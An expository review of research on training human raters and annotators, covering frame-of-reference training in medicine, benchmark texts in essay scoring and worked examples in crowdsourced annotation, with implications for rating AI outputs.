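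A study of teaching by junior doctors shows the overlap clearly. In *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument* (2024), Frey-Vogel, Dzara and colleagues gave six medical faculty members a three-hour frame-of-reference workshop on a new 23-item form. Three of the form's developers had set the expert scores for the training videos, and one of them also ran the workshops. Agreement among the six, measured by the intraclass correlation, rose from 0.04 to 0.64, and their exact agreement with the expert scores improved by 36%. The study had no control group, so some of the gain may have come from using the form a second time.

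Frey-Vogel and colleagues also compared the trained raters' scores with separate judgements of each junior doctor's teaching, which the hospitals had made earlier for their own purposes. The correlation was 0.34, so the two measures shared only about 12% of their variance. This check was not fully independent, because several researchers had helped make the hospitals' judgements at two of the three sites.

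This overlap does little harm when the trainers have the right to decide what counts as good performance, as an AI developer does when it sets its own policy on which requests a chatbot should refuse. It is a problem when the trainers can be wrong, for example about whether a medical answer is correct.

### Doctors who assess trainees

Supervising doctors watch trainees examine and advise patients, then record their judgement on a form. Supervisors who watch the same encounter often give it different ratings. In *Guidelines*, a review of research on such observation, Kogan, Hatala and colleagues (2017) attribute this partly to personal standards that doctors acquire over years of practice. Many doctors judge trainees against their own way of working.

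In the most encouraging trial, published in 2004, Eric Holmboe and colleagues randomly assigned internal medicine physicians to training or no training on the mini-CEX, a short form for rating a trainee's encounter with a patient. The guidelines, which Holmboe co-wrote, describe an eight-hour frame-of-reference session that included live practice with people playing trainees and patients. Vergis and colleagues describe a four-day workshop, presumably because the session was part of a longer course. Eight months later, the trained physicians were modestly less lenient and more accurate. Vergis and colleagues report that agreement also improved.

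Holmboe's positive result is unusual. Vergis and colleagues found 14 studies of rater training for physicians, and 10 of them showed no benefit. The other positive results came from a one-hour session that made physicians more accurate when using a checklist, and from two papers in which home training improved the quality of written reports on trainees. The reviewers considered only Holmboe's study high quality.

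None of the four studies of surgical skill found a benefit, but they are weaker evidence than that count suggests. Two of them report on the same trial of 47 surgeons, which Maniar's *The effect of rater training on the reliability and validity* also describes. Researchers randomly assigned the surgeons to a frame-of-reference video or no training, then had them rate trainees' suturing and knot-tying. Another study tested rater error training on only eight surgeons. Its untrained group already had a reliability of 0.80, against 0.71 for the trained group, so there was little room to improve. The remaining study compared long and short frame-of-reference sessions. Surgeons matched the expert scores 88% of the time after the long session and 80% after the short one. The difference favored the longer session, as expected, but was not statistically significant with 44 surgeons.

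Small trials like these would often miss a real benefit. If researchers compare the average accuracy of 24 trained and 23 untrained raters, they have only about a 40% chance of detecting an effect of 0.50, the size the later meta-analysis found in workplaces. They would need about 64 raters per group for an 80% chance. Researchers had calculated the required number of raters in only two of the 14 studies.

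A larger trial found a small improvement. In *Can Rater Training Improve the Quality and Accuracy of Workplace-Based Assessment*, Kogan, Dine and colleagues (2023) randomised 94 physicians, of whom 77 finished. The trained group had an in-person session, then online lessons spread over time. Both groups assessed ten scripted videos at the start and again at follow-up, deciding how much supervision each trainee would need and writing comments. At follow-up, the trained physicians chose the correct level of supervision 58.1% of the time and the controls 49.7%, a difference of 8.4 percentage points.

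Training changed the physicians' comments more than their ratings. Trained physicians made an average of 6.14 observations, compared with 4.33 for the controls. Both accurate and inaccurate observations became more common, and the accurate share was almost the same in the two groups. Kogan and colleagues attribute this partly to excessive strictness.

### When a whole group becomes stricter

Other medical studies also report greater strictness. *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations*, a review of examiner training, includes a trial by Weitz and colleagues (2014) with 21 physicians. Some attended a 90-minute workshop, where they scored four videos of differing quality and discussed the results. Four days later, they and the untrained physicians began scoring recordings of 242 medical students. The trained physicians gave lower scores, but their scores were no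 closer to the expert panel's. Donato, Pangaro and colleagues (2008) tested a new form in *Evaluation of a novel assessment form for observing medical residents*. Kappa was 0.52 with the new form and 0.30 with the old one. The new form may have improved overall accuracy, but it may also have made raters too severe.

In Holmboe's trial, less leniency accompanied greater accuracy, so a shift toward strictness is sometimes a correction. If the shift goes too far, the raters all make the same error of being too strict.

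The harm depends on how people use the scores. Examiners who have all become too harsh will fail trainees who deserve to pass. Clinicians in a psychiatric drug trial may score patients on the Hamilton depression scale, for which standardised rater training exists. If they all score two points too high, the difference between the drug and placebo groups stays the same. Random disagreement is the greater danger in such a trial, because if the reliability of the scores halves, the trial needs about twice as many patients to detect the same effect.

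Ratings of AI outputs can resemble either case. Uniform harshness mostly cancels out when the same raters compare two versions of a chatbot, but it can decide whether a developer releases a model if the model's outputs must reach a fixed score.

### An intensive programme in anesthesiology

Sinz, Banerjee and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability of simulation-based assessment for practicing physicians*, describe training far longer than any workplace session. Nine academic anesthesiologists trained to judge recordings of anesthesiologists handling simulated emergencies, such as a hidden haemorrhage during surgery. A project panel first agreed on scores for 24 recordings. The raters then attended two days of in-person training, where they saw video examples of each aspect of performance at each level. Afterward, mentors worked with them one to one, first in person and later by video call.

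Raters practised until they met set limits. Their checklists of critical actions had to match the panel's exactly, and their scores for behaviour, such as communication and teamwork, had to be within one point of the panel's on a nine-point scale. Their overall ratings of behaviour and technical skill had to fall in the same broad band as the panel's. Seven of the nine raters qualified. The project team checked them periodically afterwards and found no drift.

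Raters who met the limits still scored the same performances differently. In the part of the project that Sinz and colleagues analysed, two certified raters scored 18 anesthesiologists in two emergencies each. Their scores correlated at 0.69 for behaviour and 0.57 for technical skill. For eight of the anesthesiologists, one rater's technical scores averaged 1.9 points above the other's in both emergencies. The certification rule may have allowed this, because if the middle band runs from 4 to 6, a rater who gives a 4 and another who gives a 6 are both within it.

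The study had no comparison group, so it is unclear how much of the agreement came from the training, how much came from dropping two of the nine raters, and how much the raters would have reached without training. Further training might also have achieved little, because the largest problem was that an anesthesiologist's score in one emergency barely predicted their score in the other, with correlations of about 0.2. Sinz and colleagues estimated that a reasonably reliable score for one person would require more than 20 emergencies, even with two raters for each. HealthBench's grades also varied far more by case than by grader.

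### Why the results differ

Session length explains little about why some training worked and some did not. In medicine, a one-hour session and the eight-hour one improved accuracy, but a 90-minute session did not. The guidelines also cite evidence that a half-day workshop failed to improve agreement. Workplace studies found benefits from sessions of about 45 minutes. *The Effectiveness of Training to Improve Person Perception Accuracy* (2012), a meta-analysis of attempts to teach people to judge others more accurately, found that the approach to training mattered more than its length.

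Settled habits are a better explanation. Many workplace studies used students who had never appraised anyone and so had little to unlearn, while supervising doctors already have their own standards. Kogan and colleagues offer some support for this in their 2023 trial, where they suggest that physicians who start with weaker rating skills may benefit most.

Experience cannot fully explain the results, though. Rosales Sánchez and colleagues trained 85 students and 42 employees and tested them before training, just after it and a month later. A programme combining all four kinds of training brought both groups' scores closer to expert scores for how well an employee did the assigned work. For helpfulness beyond formal duties, only the employee group improved. The six raters in Frey-Vogel's study were also experienced teachers, yet they hardly agreed before the workshop. Familiarity with the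 particular form may matter more than general experience. If so, even expert raters of AI outputs could gain from training when a rubric is new to them.

Errors in the expert scores used to measure raters' accuracy could make training look less or more effective than it is. If the errors are random, raters who have improved will still appear to miss the target, and the measured effect will shrink. The effect will grow if the errors follow the standard that the trainers teach. Agreement between raters does not depend on expert scores, so these errors cannot explain why the trial with 47 surgeons found no significant improvement in agreement, though its small sample might.

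The remaining difficulty is that frame-of-reference training combines several components, which vary between trials, and some involve no worked examples. Donato's new form may have raised agreement just by changing what doctors wrote down. Written descriptions of score levels have a less consistent effect. In *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance* (Clark and Rooney, 2021), experienced handlers scored clips of explosives search dogs, first on a numbered scale and then with a short description of each level. Agreement rose for traits such as motivation and independence, but fell for distraction. The handlers scored different clips each time, and always in the same order, so the descriptions may not have caused these changes.

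*Rater training*, an experiment in the *International Journal of Selection and Assessment*, separated the components of frame-of-reference training more carefully than earlier studies had, and used a more demanding control group. The control groups in those studies had made it easy for training to look effective. Repeated practice ratings improved accuracy, and feedback on those ratings improved it further. The instructional content raised agreement between raters but made them no more accurate than the control group.

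Other experiments disagree about the value of practice. In one, 99 undergraduates rated videotaped job interviews. Frame-of-reference training produced the most accurate ratings on three measures, while up to three rounds of practice and feedback made no difference. Hartog (1991), in *A systematic evaluation of the components of frame-of-reference training*, tested 250 students in six conditions, each of which left out one component. When the training worked, Hartog credited the expert scores, the reasons for them and the discussion among trainees. But each condition had only two college classes, so an unusually able or attentive class could have changed the result.

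Scored examples probably help most when raters commit to a rating before learning what the experts gave and why. In *Teaching raters to see*, Setnik, Park and colleagues (2026) call current training "inconsistently effective" and recommend a programme along these lines. Raters would score many short examples with immediate feedback, move on to realistic recordings, and finally discuss difficult cases with an expert. A small pilot gave promising results for reliability.

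These trials barely test anchoring bias, because everyone in a training group normally sees the same examples. However, Hartog concluded that the choice and presentation of the videos was very important to the outcome. Trainers who choose videos carelessly could therefore teach raters to agree on a standard the trainers didn't intend.

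## Essay scoring with and without benchmark texts

Most trials of frame-of-reference training cannot isolate the effect of worked examples. Research on essay scoring comes closer, because one experiment gave some raters only written criteria and gave others the same criteria plus a set of benchmark texts.

Without guidance, essay raters disagree widely. Bouwer and colleagues describe a 1961 study in which Diederich and colleagues asked 53 people from different professions to grade 300 texts without any criteria. Every text received at least five different grades. The average correlation between raters ranged from 0.22 among business executives to 0.41 among English teachers. Some raters cared most about ideas, others about form, style, mechanics or wording.

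Benchmark texts could reduce this disagreement by giving raters a shared idea of an average text, which would make them more similar in severity. The texts could also show raters how to weigh strong ideas against poor spelling, which would make their rankings more alike.

### Three ways to score the same letters

Bouwer and colleagues used persuasive letters by 34 primary school pupils. Each pupil had written two letters to a company about a problem with a sales promotion, one about collecting points from candy bars and the other about collecting Smurfs at a supermarket. Thirty-six undergraduates without prior training each scored all 34 letters on one of the topics, which took about an hour.

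The researchers randomly assigned 11 raters to holistic scoring, 13 to a checklist and 12 to benchmark texts. The holistic raters gave each letter an overall mark from 1 to 10 based on its content, structure, style, letter-writing conventions, and grammar and spelling. The benchmark raters had five letters on the same topic, placed at 70, 85, 100, 115 and 130, with explanations that applied the same criteria, and could give scores outside that range. The holistic and benchmark groups therefore differed mainly in the worked examples and the numbers on the scale.

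To choose the benchmarks, Bouwer and colleagues started from scores that juries of three had given independently to letters from the same project. They scaled these scores to an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15. From the letters close to each of the five positions, they picked the most representative one on which the jurors agreed closely. This method produces clear examples at even intervals, but it tends to leave out letters that divide raters, such as a persuasive one full of spelling mistakes, so raters get little help with the cases they find hardest.

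### Severity and ranking

Bouwer and colleagues then worked out how much of the variance in scores came from each source.

| Source of variance | Holistic | Benchmarks | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differences between pupils | 23% | 33% | 28% |
| Differences between the two topics | 6% | 6% | 0% |
| Pupils doing better on one topic than on the other | 10% | 18% | 27% |
| Severity of raters | 35% | 8% | 8% |
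| Disagreement about particular letters, and random error | 26% | 35% | 37% |

Under holistic scoring, a letter's score depended more on who rated it than on who wrote it. Benchmarks cut the share of score variation due to rater severity from 35% to 8%, but did not significantly improve the reliability of a single rater's scores. That reliability was higher with benchmarks than with holistic scoring for the candy-bar letters (0.64 against 0.48) and lower for the Smurf letters (0.48 against 0.60).

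Both results can be true because the reliability figures are Cronbach's alphas, and alpha, like Borman's correlation measure, doesn't measure differences in severity between raters. Two raters whose scores are always three points apart have a perfect alpha of 1, so benchmarks could close that gap without changing alpha.

One rater's reliability differs more between holistic scoring and scoring with benchmarks when severity counts as error. Among letters on one topic, real differences in quality come from differences between pupils and from pupils doing better on one topic than the other. Together these make up 33% of the variance under holistic scoring and 51% with benchmarks. Without severity, one rater's reliability is 33 / (33 + 26), or 0.56, under holistic scoring and 51 / (51 + 35), or 0.59, with benchmarks. With severity counted as error, it is 33 / (33 + 35 + 26), or 0.35, under holistic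 scoring and 51 / (51 + 8 + 35), or 0.54, with benchmarks.

The benchmarks may only have made raters more alike in severity. If severity had fallen from 35% to 8% of the variance and nothing else had changed, the share due to differences between pupils would have risen from 23% to 33%, the same as the share with benchmarks. Disagreement about particular letters would have risen to 37%, close to the actual 35%. There is no sign that raters learned to weigh ideas against spelling in a more similar way. Making raters equally severe is still valuable when different people rate different outputs, because otherwise an output's score depends on who rates it.

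The 35% for holistic scoring comes from only 11 raters, four on one topic and seven on the other, so one or two unusually harsh or generous ones could account for much of it. The small groups may also explain why benchmarks looked better on one topic and worse on the other.

The benchmarks did not noticeably change which letters raters preferred. After correction for random error, average scores from the benchmark and holistic groups correlated at 1.00 for the candy-bar letters and 0.96 for the Smurf letters. If raters had learned from the examples to reward some irrelevant feature, these correlations should have been lower.

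But the benchmarks may have shifted the overall level of the scores. The 34 pupils were randomly selected from the project that supplied the benchmarks, so their letters should have averaged close to 100. Raters using the benchmarks gave the candy-bar letters an average of 91 and the Smurf letters 83. Ordinary letters may have looked poor beside the best benchmarks, or the undergraduates may have been harsher than the juries. Bouwer and colleagues did not compare the ratings with criterion scores, so their results do not show which explanation is right. The 8% for severity would not reveal a shift that all the raters shared.

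### A checklist without examples

The checklist raters answered 15 yes-or-no questions about each letter, such as whether the arguments were convincing and whether it had a formal salutation. Checking for a salutation leaves a rater little room to be harsh or generous. The raters saw no worked examples, but severity accounted for 8% of the variance, the same as with benchmarks. By the calculation above, one rater's reliability was 0.60 without severity and 0.55 with it, almost the same as with benchmarks.

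The checklist's weakness was that a pupil's result depended heavily on the topic. Differences in how well individual pupils did on the two topics accounted for 27% of the variance in checklist scores, compared with 18% for benchmarks and 10% for holistic scoring. Some questions applied to only one assignment, such as whether the pupil mentioned the eight points already collected, and a pupil who forgot that detail lost a mark however well they wrote.

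This matters to anyone who wants to measure how well a pupil writes in general. Suppose each pupil writes four letters and two different raters score each one. The reliability of the pupil's average with benchmarks is then:

33 / (33 + 6/4 + 18/4 + 8/8 + 35/8) = 0.74

The same calculation gives 0.69 for the checklist and 0.66 for holistic scoring. Both methods need a third rater per letter to reach 0.70, the level Bouwer and colleagues treat as acceptable. Benchmarks therefore reduce the number of raters needed from three to two, a useful but modest gain.

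Rubric checks of AI outputs, such as HealthBench's, resemble this checklist. Worked examples may therefore add less to these checks than to overall scores, except on criteria that need judgement, such as whether an explanation is clear.

### Other topics and another genre

Benchmark texts would take a lot of work if every new task needed its own set. In a second study, Bouwer and colleagues had ten undergraduates score 120 texts: 40 candy-bar letters, 40 Smurf letters, and 40 letters advising another pupil on how to get good grades for writing. Five raters used the candy-bar benchmarks for all the texts, and the other five used the Smurf benchmarks. All had 15 minutes of training, including practice on a poor, an average and a good letter.

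| Letters | Average score, candy-bar benchmarks | Average score, Smurf benchmarks | Alpha, candy-bar benchmarks | Alpha, Smurf benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candy bars | 89.9 | 88.9 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Smurfs | 90.5 | 94.1 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Advice | 90.8 | 88.4 | 0.87 | 0.84 |

Changing the topic made no significant difference to reliability. Changing the genre significantly reduced it for the raters with Smurf benchmarks, whose alpha fell from 0.92 to 0.84. Those figures describe the average of five raters. For one rater, the equivalent fall is from about 0.70 to 0.51. The drop among raters with candy-bar benchmarks was smaller and not statistically significant. Raters also found letters harder to score when they differed from their benchmarks. On a five-point scale where lower numbers meant harder, they gave 3.9 to letters that matched their benchmarks, 3.5 to letters on the other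 topic and 1.3 to the advice letters.

Every rater scored the matching letters first, then those on the other topic, and the advice letters last. Tiredness could explain some of the fall on the advice letters, and practice could have hidden a fall when the topic changed. Nobody scored the advice letters without benchmarks, so they may just be harder to judge.

The averages also allow a comparison that Bouwer and colleagues did not make. Two groups scored the same letters with different benchmarks, which is the design needed to detect bias from the choice of examples. Their averages differed by 1.0 point on the candy-bar letters, 3.6 on the Smurf letters and 2.4 on the advice letters, all less than a quarter of the scale's standard deviation of 15. These small differences are encouraging, but the test was mild because the researchers built both benchmark sets by the same method from similar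 letters. Anchor papers from different school grades would provide a harder test. With only five raters per group, chance could also hide a real shift of several points.

### Training with benchmark essays

The raters in Bouwer's experiments had 15 minutes of training at most. Other studies have raters discuss benchmark essays at length, and many analyse the results with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates the quality of an essay from the severity of its rater. In a simple form:

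log(Pₖ / Pₖ₋₁) = B − C − Fₖ

Pₖ is the probability that a rater gives the essay a score of k, B is the essay's quality, C is the rater's severity, and Fₖ is the difficulty of reaching k rather than the score below. Self-consistent raters give scores close to those the model predicts from their own severity, even if they are much harsher than everyone else.

*Using FACETS to model rater training effects* (Cushing Weigle, 1998) applied this model to 16 raters of an English placement exam at the University of California, Los Angeles, who scored essays before and after training. According to *Comparing the Effectiveness of Self-Paced and Collaborative Frame-of-Reference Training* (Raczynski, 2014), the raters studied expert-scored benchmarks during training and discussed the difficult ones. Before training, the eight inexperienced raters were harsher and less self-consistent than the eight experienced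 ones. Training narrowed that gap and made most raters more self-consistent, but significant differences in severity remained. Weigle's 1994 work reached a similar conclusion, and *Rater Training for Scoring Rubrics* quotes her view that training "cannot make raters into duplicates of each other".

Weigle's result seems to conflict with Bouwer's, where benchmarks reduced differences in severity but changed consistency little. The conflict may be small, because severity differences can shrink considerably and still be statistically significant, and some remained in Bouwer's study too. Bouwer's raters also compared every letter with the benchmarks as they scored it, which may control severity better than studying examples beforehand. Weigle had no untrained group, so practice could explain part of the improvement in consistency.

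A rater with stable severity causes less trouble than an erratic one because statisticians can estimate the severity and adjust for it. But Raczynski points out that a generally harsh rater may score a particular essay correctly, and adjusting that score would make it wrong.

Later findings differ on how much training reduces differences in severity. Elder, Barkhuizen and colleagues (2007), in *Evaluating rater responses to an online training program for L2 writing assessment*, had eight raters score benchmark samples online. The training had a marginal effect, and raters varied considerably in how receptive they were to it. *Re-training writing raters online* (Knoch, Read and von Randow, 2007) reports that raters became more similar in severity after both online and face-to-face training. However, the researchers did not assign the 16 raters at random, and the study had no untrained group.

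Sata and Karakaya (2022), in *Investigating the Impact of Rater Training on Rater Errors*, found only a limited improvement after giving 22 student teachers four hours of frame-of-reference and rater error training. The number who were significantly harsh or lenient fell from 17 to 13, while it stayed at 12 out of 23 in an untrained group. Sata and Karakaya call the effect large, but their statistical test compares the direction in which each group's average severity moved. The trained raters became slightly more lenient and the untrained raters slightly harsher, which does not show that the trained raters became more similar in severity. The researchers had also excluded 12 people whose first ratings fitted the model poorly and who may have needed training most.

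Much longer training has not solved the problem either. Norway's government dropped a national writing test because raters disagreed too much, then commissioned a new one with a panel of trained teachers. *Teachers as raters* (Skar and Jølle, 2017) describes the panel's workshops, which lasted two or three days and were held seven times in the first two years and twice a year afterwards. Teachers studied benchmark texts and difficult cases, then rated 40 to 50 texts per workshop in changing pairs. Five years after the panel began, Skar and Jølle had eight randomly chosen members, each with two to five years on the panel, score the same 50 texts. The scores still varied widely. Part of every workshop was unsupervised, so pairs may have settled some disagreements by their own standards.

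Screening may account for some of the rater performance usually credited to training. *A comparison of newly-trained and experienced raters on a standardized writing assessment* (2016) found that 14 new raters' scores were about as reliable and valid as those of 16 experts, but the 14 included only trainees who had passed an accuracy test.

### Studying benchmarks alone or in a group

To test whether discussion makes benchmark essays effective, Raczynski randomly assigned 66 experienced raters to study them either in a group or alone, and 62 finished. Both groups used the same materials for a tenth-grade writing test in the US state of Georgia. For each of four aspects of writing, they had 18 benchmark essays with written reasons for the scores, plus ten more for practice. One group discussed the essays with a trainer and colleagues. The others worked at their own pace and each met twice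 with a trainer.

All the raters then scored 50 essays from 1 to 5, and Raczynski counted how often they matched the expert score exactly. Overall, they matched it about 71% of the time for ideas, 76% for organisation and 73% for style. The two formats differed by no more than about 1.5 percentage points on any of these, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The study could have missed a small effect, but a large advantage for group discussion is unlikely.

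Discussion may improve raters' confidence more than their agreement. In *Improving Reliability in Assessing Integrative Learning Using Rubrics* (2023), 12 university teachers learned to score student portfolios, half individually and half in a group. The group format made teachers more confident in their scores but did not improve agreement.

Both of Raczynski's groups had benchmarks, so these comparisons do not measure the benchmarks' effect. On a speaking test in Davis (2014), example responses alone may have been enough to make raters self-consistent. Training then improved their agreement and accuracy.

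Raczynski's raters were least accurate on essays that had divided the experts. When scoring ideas, raters who trained alone matched the expert score about 79% of the time if all four experts had agreed, but only 63% if one had dissented. Group discussion did not significantly reduce this drop, and for organisation the drop was larger among raters who had trained in a group. Raczynski left out essays on which the experts split evenly, both from the benchmarks and from the 50 test essays, so accuracy in everyday scoring is probably lower than these figures.

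## Examples in instructions for data annotation

Raczynski kept the most divisive essays out of the training benchmarks. Researchers who study data annotation, in which people label images or text to train and test AI systems, have instead tried choosing examples because they are hard to classify. Other annotation researchers have found that people copy features of the examples that nobody meant to teach.

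### Borderline examples

The question "Is there a dog in this image?" is hard to answer for a wolf, a cartoon or a hot dog. Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease (2021, *In Search of Ambiguity*) asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, to find images online that the instructions did not clearly cover. Workers gave each image a short tag, such as "toy dog". The researchers then labeled some of these images yes or no and added them to the instructions, which other workers used to label 40 test images.

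The study used three questions, each with two possible meanings, which made six tasks. Workers could not tell from the question alone which meaning the researchers intended, so accuracy measured how well they worked it out. Nine workers completed each version of each task. The figures are percentages of correct labels.

| Question | Intended meaning | No examples | Random examples | Ambiguous images | Tags only | Images and tags |
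|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog? | Dogs, including small breeds | 75.6 | 83.0 | 88.0 | 91.0 | 91.4 |
| Is there a dog? | Dogs and similar animals, such as wolves | 70.1 | 66.4 | 89.5 | 91.0 | 87.0 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Animals easily mistaken for dogs | 47.8 | 59.0 | 68.5 | 79.0 | 81.8 |
| Is there a fake dog? | Cartoons, toys, robots, statues and objects | 78.7 | 85.5 | 85.8 | 87.0 | 86.4 |
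| Is there a toy dog? | Small breeds, such as Chihuahuas | 69.1 | 78.7 | 89.2 | 91.0 | 88.3 |
| Is there a toy dog? | Stuffed toys and robots | 92.9 | 96.0 | 93.5 | 96.9 | 96.6 |

Accuracy across the six tasks averaged 72% without examples, 78% with random examples and 86% with ambiguous images. Borderline examples help because they narrow down where the boundary could be much more than clear ones do. Suppose answers range in quality from 0 to 100, and a rater sees one at 10 marked "reject" and one at 90 marked "accept". Any cut-off between 10 and 90 fits both examples. Examples at 45 and 55, labelled the same way, would narrow that range from 80 points to 10.

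Random examples lowered accuracy on one task, in which the researchers wanted workers to count wolves and foxes as dogs. Workers labelled them correctly 37% of the time without examples and 15% of the time with random ones. Pictures of ordinary dogs may have reinforced the everyday meaning of the word. But the percentages are consistent with only three images, each judged by nine workers, so the difference is about six answers.

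On the same task, workers with random examples correctly labeled 99% of clear images and 42% of ambiguous ones. Most of the nine workers gave the wrong answer on the ambiguous images, so a majority vote would have been wrong. This shared error probably came mainly from what people normally mean by "dog".

Tags without pictures beat pictures without tags on all six tasks. Workers who see a tag such as "robot dog", marked "no", know which feature matters, while workers who see only the picture have to guess. But a tag with a verdict is closer to a line in a rubric than to a worked example, so a more detailed rubric might have helped just as much. The images still helped show what such a rubric should cover. Pradhan and colleagues didn't learn that "toy dog" is a name for small breeds until a worker submitted a picture of a Chihuahua.

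Workers also generalised from the examples, but not always correctly. No example showed a stuffed toy, yet after seeing robot dogs marked "no", workers labelled stuffed toys correctly every time, up from 22% without examples. On another group of odd images that the examples didn't cover, accuracy fell from 89% to 76%. The test set contained many hard cases by design, so borderline examples would probably raise accuracy less on ordinary data.

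### Examples matched to each item

A fixed set of examples can cover only a few boundaries. DEXA, the system for labelling medical abstracts, picks new ones for every item. Zlabinger and colleagues divided 191 expert-labelled reports into 150 that supplied examples and 41 that tested the workers. A program called BioSent2Vec turned each sentence into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. To find the closest matches, DEXA compared embeddings by cosine similarity:

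similarity = (p · a) / (|p| × |a|)

Here p is the embedding of an expert-labelled sentence and a is the embedding of the sentence the worker is labelling. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and near 0 when the sentences have little in common.

Individual workers had an average kappa with the experts of 0.68 using DEXA and 0.40 with fixed examples. Majority votes of three workers also came closer to the experts' labels with DEXA, as these kappas show:

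| What workers highlighted | Fixed examples | DEXA |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 0.702 | 0.780 |
| Treatments | 0.455 | 0.757 |
| Outcomes | 0.352 | 0.694 |

The comparison was not randomised. The labels made with fixed examples came from an earlier project with 403 workers and a different interface, while 26 workers used DEXA. Some of the gain could be because those 26 workers were unusually careful.

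Workers found at least one of the three examples useful for 64% to 78% of sentences, depending on the task. When they labelled treatments, their kappa was 0.67 on sentences where they found an example useful and 0.41 on the rest. The examples may not have caused all of that difference, because sentences with common wording are probably both easier to label and easier to match with examples.

Using more workers can be as good as using better examples when enough of the workers already understand the task. For participants, combining annotations from about 11 workers per sentence and giving more weight to reliable workers produced a kappa of 0.867 with fixed examples, higher than DEXA's result. For treatments, the same method reached only 0.633.

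Matching examples by meaning may work less well for rating AI outputs. For a medical answer with a wrong dose, a program like BioSent2Vec would probably retrieve other answers about the same drug, whether or not they contained an error. A rater might learn more from an answer that contains the same kind of mistake about a different drug.

### Expert examples compared with practice

The workplace and medical trials suggested that people learn most from an expert's score if they give their own score first. Doroudi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *Toward a Learning Science for Complex Crowdsourcing Tasks*, found the reverse on a different kind of task, in which workers answered difficult questions by searching the web and wrote down their steps. The researchers assigned workers to five groups in rotation, and each trained group completed two training tasks before the test questions.

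| Training | Test answers correct | Workers who completed a test question | Training cost per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 53% | $0.00 |
| Answering two extra questions | 54% | 25% | $2.43 |
| Answering two extra questions, then seeing expert solutions | 51% | 26% | $2.44 |
| Reading two expert solutions | 61% | 52% | $0.20 |
| Checking two other workers' solutions | 55% | 44% | $1.00 |

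Reading expert solutions was the cheapest form of training and produced the highest accuracy. Workers who tried the questions before seeing the same solutions did worst of the trained groups, but they were the least likely to make the common mistake of stopping at an intermediate answer. Doroudi and colleagues suggest that these workers looked at the expert solutions only to see where they had gone wrong and did not study the method.

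Of the workers in the two practice groups who might have reached the test if they had been in the example group, about half dropped out before it. If the more persistent workers were also more able, the advantage of reading examples is larger than it appears in the table. Frame-of-reference trainers also discuss the reasons for each score, which may prevent the superficial reading that Doroudi and colleagues suspected.

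In a second experiment, workers who checked two fairly long solutions by other workers answered 69% of test questions correctly, compared with 59% for those who read expert solutions. The first group had only 34 people, and the researchers selected it after the experiment. Among the solutions that workers had checked earlier, longer ones tended to teach more, and whether the final answer was right made no clear difference. Correctness could plausibly matter little for web searches, where a failed attempt can still demonstrate a good method, but in rating, an example with the wrong score would teach the wrong standard.

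The expert solutions also led workers to write more. Workers who had read them wrote 625 characters on average, compared with 492 for untrained workers, even though the researchers told them that the solutions were more thorough than necessary. The two solutions were 1,271 and 1,999 characters long.

### Copying the examples

*Don't Blame the Annotator* (Parmar, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) examined whether workers copied patterns from the examples in their instructions. It covered 14 datasets that test how well AI systems understand language. Workers had written most of the questions in these datasets after reading instructions with about eight examples on average. For each dataset, the researchers looked for phrases that recurred in the examples, merged similar ones and selected the most frequent as the dominant pattern. On average, 72.7% of the examples and 60.5% of the workers' questions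 followed this pattern.

In DROP, a test of numerical reasoning, the pattern was "How many" followed by a term such as "field goals", "yards" or "touchdowns". It appeared in 70% of the examples and 62.5% of the workers' questions.

These averages do not show that annotators copied the examples, because some patterns are common ways to begin a question. In one dataset, "what" followed by a verb such as "is" or "did" appeared in 14% of the examples but about 40% of the questions. However, datasets for similar tasks had different dominant patterns, and each dataset's pattern matched its own instructions. Parmar and colleagues also asked ten graduate students to write questions for two of the datasets, with and without examples.

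| | With examples | Without examples |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about duration that used "how long" | 68% | 38% |
| Different patterns in the duration questions | 4 | 10 |
| Questions for a reading test that used "What is the name" | 32% | 8% |
| Different patterns in the reading questions | 5 | 9 |

The examples made both phrases more common and reduced variety. But 38% of the duration questions used "how long" even without examples, so copying explains less of the pattern than the dataset averages suggest. Ten students are also too few for a precise estimate.

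To measure the effect on AI systems, Parmar and colleagues trained models only on questions that followed the dominant pattern, then tested them on questions with and without it. They scored answers by F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 100. Across six datasets, the smaller version of the T5 model averaged 52.6 on questions with the pattern and 44.0 on those without it. The larger version averaged 54.5 and 50.0.

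The gap was widest on DROP, where another model scored 75.7 on questions with the pattern and 31.8 on the rest. After training on both kinds, the same model scored 78.9 on the questions without the pattern, so difficulty alone doesn't explain the gap. When the researchers trained T5 on all the questions, the average gap shrank to 5.2 points for the smaller version and 1.4 for the larger. Both versions have fewer than a billion parameters, so today's much larger models may be less affected. But a test set full of one kind of question can still make a system look more capable than it is.

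The workers in these datasets were writing questions, and could save effort by reusing a template. Raters are given the output and have no wording to copy, so the 60.5% figure does not measure the size of any bias in ratings. The result does show that people pick up accidental regularities from a handful of examples, and raters could do the same with a feature such as length.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports anchoring among crowd workers who saw labels suggested by a language model during a deliberately ambiguous task. Worked examples probably anchor annotators less than suggested labels do, because they show answers for other cases rather than for the item being labelled.

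As one remedy, Parmar and colleagues propose giving each worker a different random selection from a growing, varied pool of examples. For raters, this could replace one shared error with many different ones, which a majority vote would partly remove. It could also lower agreement, and a manager who judged the project by kappa might conclude that the change had failed. *LINGO* (Arunkumar, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a tool that helps instruction writers find such patterns. The examples have to be specific enough to convey the task but varied enough not to restrict what workers produce.

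### Guidelines that produce agreement

Detailed guidelines can greatly increase agreement, even on a subject as contested as hate speech. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 online workers to three groups of 20, and every worker labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
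|---|---|---|
| Give your personal opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

Giving annotators a short definition produced no more agreement than asking for their opinions. The researchers chose only posts on which an earlier panel of three had split two to one, so the guidelines would probably make less difference on typical posts.

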